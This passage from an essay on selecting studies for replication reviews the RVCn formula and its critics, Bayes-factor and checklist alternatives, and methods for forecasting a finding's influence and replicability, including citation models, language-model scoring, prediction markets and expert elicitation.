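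A team that already has a favourite study could adjust the formula or the criteria until that study ranked first. *Exploring a formal approach to selecting studies for replication* (Isager, Lakens and colleagues, 2023) advises teams to register both before they start. People can also manipulate the inputs. If a funder measured value by social media attention, for instance, applicants could post links to the study they wanted to replicate.

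### Testing the formula

If RVCn measures what it should, studies that researchers have chosen to replicate should score higher than other studies. Isager and colleagues compared 167 replicated studies, mostly in psychology, with 4,071 studies from the tables of psychology meta-analyses. They assumed that few of the second group had been replicated. The median RVCn was 1.01 for the replicated studies and 0.22 for the others, and a randomly chosen replicated study would score higher than a randomly chosen study from the second group about 80% of the time. Both parts of the formula contributed to the difference, because the replicated studies had more citations a year (a median of 9.25 against 2.67) and smaller samples (57 against 113).

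They regard this as weak evidence, partly because of problems with the data. They counted citations in 2020, years after the replicators chose their studies. They could not score 11,033 of the 15,104 comparison studies they had collected because information was missing. Many of the replicated studies also came from the large 2015 psychology project, which selected all its targets by the same procedure.

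A more basic problem is that the test assumes that researchers' past choices were good. If researchers tend to choose badly, a formula that matches their choices is no better. If the scores had not differed, the formula might have been right and the researchers wrong. Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij (2025), in *Thinking beyond RVCN*, add that if researchers already chose the most useful targets, nobody would need a formula. In a reply to this and other commentaries, Isager and colleagues conceded that the test was "perhaps even the least severe test" that RVCn should have passed, and that they still did not know what a severe one would look like.

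In a separate study, Isager and colleagues examined whether the formula was practical by applying it to brain-imaging research in social neuroscience. Student assistants read 1,500 randomly selected papers to find the sample sizes. After excluding unsuitable studies, the team had scores for 1,358.

Collecting the data went fairly well. Three people who coded the same 250 studies agreed exactly on the sample size in 77% of cases. Citation counts from different databases gave almost the same ranking. A paper's average citations per year up to 2019 correlated at 0.75 with its citations in 2020, although more elaborate forecasts may do better. The choice of measure mattered much more than the database. When the team replaced citations with a score for attention in the news and on social media, only two studies stayed in the top ten.

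The results looked worse when the team inspected 44 studies from the top and bottom of the rankings. About a quarter had been wrongly included or recorded. Eight were not social neuroscience, one did not use the right kind of brain imaging, two were listed with the wrong sample size and one had been counted as two studies. Other scores were correct but misleading. Many of the top-ranked studies had tested each participant repeatedly, which can give precise results with few people. One paper seemed to owe most of its citations to its literature review.

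The team concluded that the attempt had not succeeded. It had hoped to collect better measures of uncertainty, but often could not tell which of a paper's many statistical tests supported its main claim. It now recommends starting with a narrower set of studies with similar designs, so that a small sample means roughly the same thing in each.

### What citations and sample size miss

The journal *Meta-Psychology* published the RVCn paper with several commentaries. Bekkers (2025), in *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, rejected both of the formula's measures because authors and journals can inflate citation counts, and a small sample may mean that the researchers had good reason to expect a large effect. Bekkers would give priority to claims that could do serious harm if they were false and people acted on them. Among these, the best targets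 would be well-documented studies whose claims a replication could test more severely than the original did.

Bekkers also cites evidence that papers that fail to replicate collect more citations than papers that replicate, though Dworkin suspected that influential papers are more reliable than average. If the evidence Bekkers cites is right, choosing targets by citations would lead to many failed replications. That would be a serious problem for a funder trying to measure how reliable a field is, but not for one trying to correct influential mistakes.

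Isager and colleagues agreed that citations are a crude measure and welcomed alternatives. For example, they liked a proposal by another commentator, Beerdsen, to count references in legal documents for research used in court cases. They also said that anyone inspecting the top group should consider societal impact and the quality of the original test, and let these override the ranking where appropriate.

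This answer helps only the studies that reach the top group. If a medical guideline relies on a study with few citations, the study may score too low for anyone to inspect it. A funder can reduce this risk by letting doctors, officials and other users of research nominate studies for inspection regardless of score.

In fields such as political science and economics, samples often run into the thousands. With samples that large, 1/√n is close to zero, so the scores are small and close together. Bomm, Peterson and Bakker (2025), in *Replication Value Usage and its Performance for Large Sample Sizes*, suggest replacing 1/√n with 1/log(n + 1). They argue that this would distinguish better between large studies and stop citations from dominating the score. Isager and colleagues called the idea very sensible for these fields.

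But the change would have the opposite effect, giving citations more weight relative to sample size. Increasing a sample from 50 to 3,000 divides the score by 7.7 under the original formula, but by only about 2 under the revised one. The gaps between large studies look bigger only because all the scores are bigger.

The revision can also change the ranking. If candidate B collected 40 citations a year instead of 20, its original score would be 2.0, below A's 3.16. Under the revised formula, B would score 6.7 and A 5.4. A better solution is to rank studies only against others in the same field, or to compare each study's sample size with what is typical in its field.

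### How people might misuse the score

Other critics worried more about how people would use RVCn. Rainey (2025), in *Use and Misuse of a Fast Approximation*, considers it helpful for comparing hundreds of studies but fears that busy people will use it instead of thinking. A team might make a careful case for replicating a study, and an overworked referee might still reject the proposal because the original had a large sample or few citations. Either could be a bad reason, because some effects are hard to measure precisely even in large samples, and a study with few citations may be the only evidence on its question.

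This has already started to happen. Feldman (2025), in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, reports that reviewers had cited replication value when assessing replications that his team had finished and submitted to journals. He argues that nearly any first replication of a published study is worth publishing, because replications make up only about 0.2% of publications in psychology. If a journal thought that the original was important enough to publish, it should think the same of the replication. Replicators also find errors in the original paper, update its measures and produce materials that others can reuse. (Feldman's team has completed more than 120 replications, which he acknowledges has probably influenced his views.)

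Isager and colleagues replied that some journals judge papers only on their methods, so publication there is not evidence of a study's importance. They also think that, with so few people doing replications, it would be a shame to spend their effort on unimportant or well-established claims.

Both sides can be right because they are mostly discussing different decisions. A ranking is useful before a replication starts, when the money could still go to another study. Once the replication is finished, the money has been spent, and rejecting the paper because of a low score only hides the result. Feldman himself accepts that replicators should set priorities.

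A score could also make replications easier to publish. Isager and colleagues suggest that a journal could promise to publish any replication of one of its own papers if that paper's RVCn is above a stated level. Researchers would then know before they started that their replication would be published. But editors might come to treat that level as a minimum, so a journal that makes this promise should say that it will still consider replications of lower-scoring papers.

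### Ranking by Bayes factors

In 2019, Sarahanne Field and three colleagues proposed a different method, which ranks studies by how ambiguous their evidence is. It uses the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it does not. The method shortlists studies with Bayes factors close to 1, meaning that the data barely favour either hypothesis. Researchers then read these studies and judge them on criteria such as theoretical importance.

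Pittelkow and colleagues compared this method with RVCn on two sets of studies they had analysed earlier. The first contained 57 significant results from *Psychological Science*, and the second 97 from a clinical psychology journal. RVCn and the Bayes factor were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.12. In the first set, the eight results they had recommended for replication had a median RVCn of 0.42, against 0.88 for the rest. In the second set, the recommended results and the rest had equal medians.

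The comparison shows that a funder's choice of method can completely change which studies it replicates, but it does not show which method is better. The earlier work used Bayes factors to choose its shortlist, so it is unsurprising that its recommendations did not score highly on a formula based on citations.

Isager and colleagues explain the difference with two papers from the first set. A study of transgender children by Olson and two colleagues had only 16 or 17 observations per condition and 303 citations, so it ranks highly on RVCn. But its Bayes factor was 126, which is strong evidence that the effect exists, although the size of the effect remains uncertain. A study by Dai and two colleagues, on how dates such as the start of a new year motivate people, had 213 participants and 123 citations, which gave it a fairly low RVCn. Its Bayes factor was 0.97 and its p-value .048, so it provided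 hardly any evidence that the effect existed.

For a funder that wants to find false claims, the Bayes factor is the better measure of doubt in these two cases. In practice it mostly picks out results with p-values just under .05. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* estimates that such results have a low probability of replicating. But the Bayes factor ignores influence, so it gives an obscure result the same priority as a famous one with equally weak evidence. A funder could correct this by multiplying citations per year by a measure of doubt based on the Bayes factor. The decision model allows any measure of value and uncertainty, and later sections describe better ways to estimate doubt.

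Bayes factors take more work to calculate. Someone has to find the test that supports each paper's main claim, which the social neuroscience team often could not do. The two sets of studies that Pittelkow and colleagues used contained only t-tests, which are simple and common. The result also depends on the effect size the analyst expects, and critics say the default settings rarely match a hypothesis that anyone holds.

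### A checklist instead of a score

Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij have since moved from formulas to a checklist, which they developed with other researchers in a 2023 study of how psychologists choose replication targets. They started with 16 considerations of their own and revised the list after surveying psychologists who had chosen a study to replicate. A panel of experts then rated each item from 1 (not important at all) to 9 (very important) over several rounds, and saw a summary of the group's views after each round. An item stayed on the list if its median rating was at least 6 and the middle half of its ratings spanned no more than two points.

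The resulting checklist covers five topics:

- **Interest:** how relevant the study is to current research.
- **Doubt:** how strong the existing evidence is, and how clearly the original paper describes its methods.
- **Impact:** what the claim means for science, theory, and policy or clinical practice.
- **Methodology:** whether the original study had flaws or signs of questionable research practices, and how widely its results apply.
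- **Feasibility:** whether the team has the money, equipment and expertise.

The checklist includes much that RVCn leaves out, and a funder can use it to see why an applicant chose a study. But it gives no score and requires someone to read each paper closely, so it is impractical for sorting 1,000 candidates. Isager and colleagues similarly argue that a checklist helps researchers explain a choice, while a formula also helps them make it. The two work well together in the four-step procedure, where researchers can use a formula to shorten a long list and the checklist to compare the top 10 or 20 studies.

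The checklist alone does little to stop a team from choosing a study first and justifying the choice afterwards. A funder could make this harder by asking applicants to also complete the checklist for two or three studies they decided against.

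## Forecasting how influential a new finding will become

Isager and colleagues point out that a replication can improve only decisions that people have not yet made. A funder therefore needs to predict how many researchers will rely on a finding before most of them have had a chance to cite it. Waiting for the citations would lose much of the benefit.

Past citations per year, the measure used in RVCn, are a poor guide to a new paper's future citations. Suppose a paper will collect 200 citations over 15 years, following the average trajectory in IFP's model. After two years it has 20, and dividing by its age plus one gives 6.7 a year, but it will receive 24 a year over the next three years. The same calculation overestimates future citations for an old paper whose yearly citations have already peaked. Isager and colleagues recommend using a proper forecast whenever the data and expertise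 are available.

Methods for forecasting a finding's influence differ mainly in how soon after publication they work. Several can identify the few papers likely to become influential, but none is precise enough to rank papers with similar prospects.

### Extrapolating from early citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, explained a paper's citation history with three mechanisms. Papers that already have many citations are more visible and so attract more. Their novelty fades with time. And papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly other researchers respond to them. Together these give a formula for a paper's total citations *t* years after publication:

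**citations by year t = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)**

Here *m* is the average number of references in a paper, set at 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The forecaster chooses the other three numbers to fit the paper's citations so far. λ is the paper's fitness, μ determines how soon its citations peak, and σ determines how long they last.

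A paper with λ = 2, μ = 1.5 and σ = 1 would have about 16 citations after two years, 59 after five and 115 after ten. Its lifetime total would be 30 × (e² − 1), or about 192. Small errors in λ have large effects because λ is an exponent. If λ were 2.2, the lifetime total would be about 241.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on physics papers from the 1960s, using each paper's first five years of citations. For 93.5% of the papers, the actual citation count 30 years after publication fell within the predicted range. This shows that the ranges were wide enough to reflect the model's uncertainty, but a range can contain most papers simply by being wide.

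The model's accuracy is disputed. Another team repeated the analysis and found that 14.75% of papers had enormous prediction errors and that the model did worse than simply using short-term citations (Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*). The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, in which a model follows chance variation in a short record too closely. They said that standard methods prevent overfitting, and that their model beat the simpler approach even without those methods.

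A later test found that the model was least accurate for the papers most likely to become highly cited. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) used ten years of citations to predict the 50-year totals of 4,669 physics papers, which it sorted into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. The 374 papers whose citations rose latest had about a 60% chance of being among the most cited tenth, yet after two years they had no more citations than the rest. The model's average error for this group was about 40%.

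A funder that wants to replicate a finding within three years of publication cannot wait for five or ten years of citations. The method is more useful for older papers, where it can indicate whether a once-famous finding will still have much influence in the future.

### Forecasting from text and networks

Other methods work on the day of publication because they use the paper itself and its links to earlier work. Some predict something other than citation counts. *MIRAI* (2026) describes one by Weis and Jacobson that predicts a paper's position in the citation network, where citations from influential papers count for more.

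*ForeCite* (2025) adapted a language model to predict a paper's average monthly citations from its text alone. On papers kept out of the training data, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.826, where 1 would be perfect. The model relied heavily on titles and abstracts even though it had more of the text.

In a larger test, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026, *LLM4Impact*) combined a language model's analysis of each paper's title and abstract with data on its authors, venue, field, date and references. They used two million papers from 2005 to 2020 and removed any information that was not available when each paper came out. They trained the system on papers published up to 2017, then forecast citations for those from 2018 to 2020.

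Forecasts of citations over five years had a typical error of 0.87 on a logarithmic scale for these newer papers, so they were commonly wrong by a factor of about 2.4. If the system predicts 50 citations, the actual number could easily be 20 or 120. For papers from the years covered by the training data, the factor was about 2.2.

Cao and colleagues also asked ordinary language models for forecasts without training them on the task. Their five-year predictions for the newer papers were typically wrong by a factor of seven or more. But these were small models, so we can infer little from this result about how well the strongest ones can forecast.

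In a further test on 20 computer science papers, changing the venue altered the forecasts more than changing the authors, the year or the most cited references. That may be reasonable, since a prominent venue brings readers, but it is a problem when forecasting the influence of a preprint, which has no journal yet.

### Asking a language model to compare or score papers

Predicting which of two papers will be cited more is easier than predicting a paper's citation count. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with no special training. A much smaller model they trained on about 720,000 pairs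 scored 82.7%.

GPT-5.4 may have been trained on later discussion of the papers, so its predictions may partly reflect hindsight. The trained model scored 83.1% on a stricter test, which used papers published in 2025, after the model's training examples ended. Those papers had had little time to be cited, so the test measured early attention rather than lasting influence.

The training data also left out pairs with similar citation counts. The more cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A funder comparing the last few papers on a shortlist will face many closer choices, where accuracy is probably lower.

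Language models have the same difficulty with fine distinctions when the standard is expert opinion. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from H1 Connect, a website where biomedical experts recommend papers. Models had to distinguish 4,994 papers that at least three experts had recommended from 4,538 papers in the same journal issues that none had recommended. After training, the best model sorted more than 80% correctly. But when models had to say whether an expert had rated a paper good, very good or exceptional, fewer than half of their answers were right, compared with a third for random guessing.

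Scores based on abstracts also depend on how authors write. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) examined one model's scores for papers in 15 life science journals. The word "we" appeared in the title or abstract of 55.5% of high-scoring papers and 39.1% of low-scoring ones. Papers about viruses, genes or mice also tended to score well. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) notes that a model can detect a claim of originality in an abstract without being able to verify it. It also cites an analysis of 20 papers in which rewriting the abstract raised the AI's rating.

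These were quality scores, whereas a citation forecast could legitimately take a topic's popularity into account. The risk is greater once authors know that a model is choosing the targets, because they can then change their wording to attract or avoid replication.

### Forecasting medical and policy use

A finding can change how doctors treat patients without attracting many citations. To forecast this kind of influence, NIH researchers developed a score called the Approximate Potential to Translate (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019, *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*). The score estimates the probability that a clinical trial or guideline will eventually cite a paper, and places the paper in one of five groups: below 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or above 95%. The NIH provides it through iCite, a free online tool.

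The forecast uses the paper's citations per year, its subject headings and the subject headings of the papers that cite it. The headings show, for example, whether the work concerned humans, animals or cells, and whether it involved a disease or a drug. Citations from papers on human disease and treatment are an especially strong sign that the finding will be used clinically.

With two years of data, the forecasts were correct for 84% of papers. That is only slightly better than always answering "no", which would have been right about 82% of the time, because only about 18% of research articles from 1995 received a clinical citation within 20 years. The F1 score is more informative because it is high only if the system finds most of the papers that go on to clinical use and raises few false alarms. It was 0.56 out of a possible 1 with two years of data and 0.68 with all the data available.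 It was only 0.36 when the system used just the paper's own subject headings, so the forecasts are not much use on the day of publication.

Total citations are a weak substitute. Among papers with eight citations, 14.9% had a clinical citation, compared with about half of papers with between 30 and 100 citations.

A paper's text may allow earlier forecasts. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* used titles, abstracts and other publication details from 43.3 million papers to predict which would appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents. Its models would score a randomly chosen paper that was later used in this way above a randomly chosen one that was not more than 90% of the time. Citations were only moderately predictive. When few papers are ever used, even a model this good can produce many false alarms.

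In its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026), the NIH acknowledged that current measures of success rely heavily on publication and citation counts. It asked for ways to assess effects on health and clinical practice, and to identify areas ripe for replication.

### Asking experts

IFP suggests that scientists' own assessments of which findings will influence future research can be more accurate than citations, when a funder can get them. Hutchins and colleagues found some evidence against this when they compared their system with 985 expert ratings of how likely a paper's results were to improve human health. The system predicted clinical citation with 81% accuracy, compared with 69% for the experts' ratings. But the comparison favoured the system, because the experts were rating health benefits rather than predicting citations, and may have foreseen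 benefits that never appeared as citations.

Experts are probably most useful for information that databases lack, such as which laboratories have already started projects based on a finding. A funder could therefore ask researchers whether they plan to use the finding in the next year, rather than how important it is.

### Late recognition and differences between fields

Some papers become influential for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Wang and colleagues give the example of Erdős and Rényi's mathematical work on networks, which received a surge of citations four decades later, when network science emerged. Older papers on superconductivity had a similar revival in the 1980s, after physicists discovered materials that superconduct at higher temperatures.

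If a paper becomes influential only long after publication, missing it early on does little harm to a replication programme, since few people are building on it yet. But the funder has to update its forecasts regularly, or it will overlook old papers that have suddenly become important.

Differences between fields cause more trouble. The usual correction is to divide a paper's citation count by its field's average, but Isager and colleagues warn that the standard field categories are too broad, and that within medicine the correction can severely underestimate the influence of clinical research. This is another reason to compare papers only within a narrow specialty, and to decide separately how much to spend on each specialty.

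### Whether unreliable papers attract more citations

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that researchers choose references mainly to persuade readers, which favours striking and statistically significant results. These are not necessarily the most reliable, so if the argument is right, a forecast of high influence might also be a warning that a finding is unreliable.

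Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers that did and did not replicate in three large projects, which covered studies from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. According to a summary in *Pandora's Box*, the papers that failed to replicate had more citations, and the difference did not change after the failures became public. But two of the three projects covered only 39 studies between them, and a few highly cited failures can greatly raise an average.

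Other evidence is mixed. Lewandowsky and Oberauer concluded that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that papers from 2013 to 2020 whose computer models others could reproduce had about 30% more citations than the rest, though reproducing a model is an easier test than replicating a finding. Clark and colleagues estimated that citations fall by 14% after a failed replication, which conflicts with the claim that they do not change, but a fall of that size would be easy to miss in a smaller sample.

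More data would help, but replications are scarce even for famous work. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found suitable replications for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies. For now, a funder should not treat high citation counts as evidence for or against a finding. If Serra-Garcia and Gneezy are right that influential findings are more likely to be false, replicating them is even more worthwhile than Dworkin's model suggests.

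### How a forecasting error changes the choice

Suppose a funder can afford to replicate only one of two new findings, and the replications would cost the same. To choose, the funder multiplies each paper's forecast citations by the chance that a replication would overturn its finding.

| | Candidate C | Candidate D |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast citations over five years | 100 | 60 |
| Chance of being overturned | 20% | 25% |
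| **Score from the forecast** | **20** | **15** |
| Actual citations over five years | 65 | 60 |
| **Score from the actual citations** | **13** | **15** |

The funder chooses C, but D would have been the better target. The forecast for C was too high by a factor of about 1.5, well below the typical error factor of 2.4 for Cao and colleagues' system.

If both forecasts have independent errors of that typical size, C has only about a 59% chance of being the better choice. If C's score were ten times D's, the chance would be about 97%. A funder can therefore use a forecast to discard papers with very low scores, but should treat C and D as tied. It could choose between them by cost, ask specialists, or wait a year to see which one researchers start to use.

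## Estimating how likely a finding is to fail

The choice between C and D also depended on the chance that a replication would overturn each finding, which a funder has to estimate before paying for one. The easiest way is to look at the finding's p-value. Groups of researchers and machine-learning models can use much more information, but so far their predictions have been little or no better. All these methods can help a funder choose targets, but none is accurate enough to replace a replication when much depends on the answer.

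Researchers usually score such forecasts in two ways. *Accuracy* is the share of forecasts that were on the right side of 50%. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasts are *well calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the findings given a 70% chance of replicating do so.

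### Reading the statistics

In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled 103 findings from four large replication projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Of the findings with a p-value of .005 or less, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. A funder who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been correct for 75 of the 103, or 73%.

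*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* gives a formula that turns any p-value into a probability. It considers every size that the true effect might have:

**chance of replicating = sum of (share × fit × power) / sum of (share × fit)**

Here *share* is how common effects of that size are in the field, *fit* is how likely such an effect was to produce the observed p-value, and *power* is the chance that a replication with the same sample size as the original would give a significant result in the same direction.

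In the earlier batch of 1,000 hypotheses, 90% have no effect and 10% have an effect that the studies have 80% power to detect. A p-value of exactly .05 is about 2.4 times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. If there is no effect, a replication has a 2.5% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that a finding with this p-value will replicate is therefore (0.1 × 2.4 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.025) / (0.1 × 2.4 + 0.9 × 1), or 19%. A p-value of .005 is about 26 times as likely if the effect exists, which raises the chance of replicating to 60%.

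Real effects come in many sizes, so the paper estimates their spread from each field's published results, after correcting for journals' preference for significant ones. It gives these chances of success for a replication the same size as the original:

| p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Social science in *Science* and *Nature* |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| .01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
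| .005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

Once adjusted for the larger samples that replicators used, the forecasts were well calibrated on 70 findings and had a Brier score of 0.216. Prediction markets scored 0.220 on the same findings.

The p-value combines the size of the effect with the size of the sample. A correlation of 0.25 among 62 people and one of 0.10 among 385 both give a p-value of about .05. The larger correlation usually deserves more doubt, because in a field where large effects are rare it is more likely to be exaggerated. Differences in sample size also explain much of the variation in replication rates between fields. In economics studies that use observational data to imitate an experiment, a finding with a p-value of .05 has a 43% to 50% chance of replicating. A funder should therefore use estimates from the same field as the finding it is considering.

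A finding that will probably fail to replicate may still be true. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of .05 has a 75% chance of failing a replication of the same size, but the chance that its true effect is close to zero is only 16%. Most of the failures would come from real effects that are smaller than the original study reported. One failure would raise the chance of a near-zero effect only from 16% to 21%, while a success would cut it to 2%. For such a finding, a funder should pay for a much larger sample or choose a different target.

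This method costs only a few minutes of reading per finding, provided that the reader can tell which test supports the main claim.

### Surveys and prediction markets

In a forecasting survey, researchers state the probability that each finding will replicate, and the organisers average their answers. In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if the finding replicates and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to profit by buying at 50 cents, and buying pushes the price up. The final price serves as the group's forecast.

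Across the 103 findings that Gordon and colleagues pooled, markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The simple p-value rule was as accurate as the markets. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) likewise found that statistical rules did nearly as well as markets and were much easier to apply to thousands of articles.

Both groups of forecasters were too optimistic. The average market price was 63% and the average survey answer 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings that the markets predicted would fail, only three replicated, while about a third of those predicted to replicate did not. In some of these failures, the replication may have missed a real effect.

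A more recent test found weaker correlations. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered well-known findings in social psychology and decision making. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 and survey answers at 0.26, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 in the pooled data. The markets predicted that 70% of the findings would replicate, and 57% did.

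An ordinary prediction market can pay its traders only if someone replicates the findings. If a funder uses prices to choose a few targets, traders have no reason to study findings that nobody will test. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried a solution with 162 traders and 41 experiments. The team promised to replicate the 12 findings with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two drawn at random from the other 17. It scaled up the payments on the random pair to offset their small chance of selection, so every finding was worth trading. The replication rate was 83% for the top 12 and 33% for the bottom 12.

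The team chose findings with extreme prices to test the market. A funder could use the same design to replicate findings with middling prices, as long as every finding still had some chance of being selected.

Traders in both of these recent studies received $50 each to invest, which comes to about $200 per finding, not counting the organisers' time. Larger markets can cost less per finding. Replication Markets (2019), a project in the SCORE programme, advertised just over $100,000 in prizes and forecast 3,000 papers, or about $33 per paper.

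### Structured expert groups

SCORE also paid for forecasts from small groups of experts, using a method called repliCATS. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe its four steps, which a facilitator usually leads with four to seven people:

1. **Investigate.** Each member reads the claim and the paper, then privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability that the claim will replicate, with reasons.
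2. **Discuss.** Members see one another's estimates and reasons, and question them.
3. **Estimate.** Each member privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. They can take a simple average or give more weight to some members, such as those who considered a wider range of reasons.

Because the organisers calculate the final answer, nobody has to give in to reach agreement.

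In an early trial on 25 claims, the method was 84% accurate, but the replication results were already public and some participants probably knew them. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports a harder test from SCORE. On 37 papers with high-powered replications, repliCATS was 68% accurate and Replication Markets 73%, a difference of only about two papers. The New York Times (2026) reported that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications.

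Groups took just under 30 minutes on average to assess a claim, so a group of five uses about two and a half hours of expert time per claim. At $60 an hour, that time would cost about $150, though most participants were unpaid or received very little.

For this cost, a funder also gets the experts' reasons. The experts may point out a weak measurement that a replication should improve, or a flaw it should not copy, such as the power pose study's gambling task.

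### Machine-learning and language models

Once built, a model can score thousands of papers very cheaply. Early results looked promising. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) describes models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi trained on 96 psychology replications and tested on 317 others, with accuracy ranging from 65% to 78%. However, critics writing in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* found major drawbacks in a replication-predicting model and warned that flaws in such models are often impossible to fix.

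Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that three AI systems built within SCORE to predict experts' assessments could not distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not.

The Center for Open Science then ran a three-round public competition. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, and the organisers kept the outcomes secret until teams had submitted their forecasts. The last column below compares the claims that the models ranked in the top and bottom fifths.

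| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

In the first round of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), every team would have done better by predicting 50% for every claim. This is surprising, because the teams had the p-value and effect size for many of the claims. Either p-values were less informative for these claims than for Gordon and colleagues' 103 findings, or the teams used them badly.

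The teams received the first round's outcomes before the second, and their median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds. People were more accurate in SCORE, although they were forecasting different claims. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* set a Brier score consistently below 0.20 as the level at which automated forecasts might become practical.

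The third round moved to research on health behaviour, and the models became overconfident. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that they had learned to predict a replication rate of over 50%, while only 46% of the new claims replicated. With 41 claims, some of the decline may be due to chance. But a funder would often want to use a model in a field with few past replications, and there its probabilities could be wrong even if its ranking of claims is useful.

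Another approach is to have a language model play the participants in a study and check whether the original effect appears in its answers. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best of four models had an F1 score of 77%. If successful replications count as hits, a model that predicted success for all 14 would have scored 78%. The models were small or are now old, so stronger ones might do better.

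People and models can also forecast together. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people trade in prediction markets alongside software agents trained on 402 past replications. These mixed markets generally did as well as or better than markets of agents alone, except in marketing and education. The test covered only five claims from each of six fields, which is too few to tell which fields suit the method.

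### Why the likeliest failure is seldom the best target

A replication is useful only if its result could change what people believe or do, so the claims with the lowest forecasts are not always the best ones to check, even for a funder that wants to find false claims. The table shows how much a replication with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would change the probability that a finding is true.

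| Before the replication | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 1% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 65% |

If three findings start with a 5%, 50% and 90% chance of being true, the replication result would determine whether the finding is more likely true or false only for the one at 50%. The finding at 5% would still probably be false after a success, and the one at 90% would still probably be true after a failure. The main exception to choosing uncertain findings, as with replication value, is a finding that specialists have given up on but other researchers still use.

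To find candidates near 50%, a funder first has to convert its forecasts, because they give the chance that a replication will succeed and not the chance that the finding is true:

**probability that the finding is true = (forecast − threshold) / (power − threshold)**

Suppose a market price puts the chance of a successful replication at 64%. Subtracting the 14 points by which markets usually overestimate that chance leaves 50%. If the replication has 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, the probability that the finding is true is (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 60%.

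The best probability to target shifts away from even odds when one mistake is much worse than the other. If wrongly trusting a treatment does nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, doctors should use it only if it is more than 90% likely to work. The treatments most worth testing are then those near 90%, because a failed replication that lowered the probability to 65% would change the decision.

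### Whether a forecast could replace a replication

A funder could buy about 375 market forecasts at $200 each with the $75,000 that Dworkin allows for one replication, so forecasting many candidates and replicating a few makes sense. Using forecasts instead of replications is harder to justify. At 73% accuracy, 27 of every 100 forecasts would be wrong, and the funder would not know which. A forecast also adds no new data, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who already disagrees with it. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts should complement replications.

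A forecast may be enough when little depends on the finding, or when nobody can repeat the study, as with research on a historical event. A very low market price may also be enough reason not to build on a finding, since the markets were rarely wrong when they predicted failure.

Users also need to know which measure of replication a forecast predicts. Lee gives an example from the large 2015 psychology project, whose data Yang and colleagues used to train their models. The replication teams judged 39% of the findings to have replicated, but when the project combined the original and new data, 68% showed a significant effect in the original direction. A model trained on the first measure may predict the second poorly, and the second better reflects how much confidence a finding deserves.

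### When authors know what the predictor rewards

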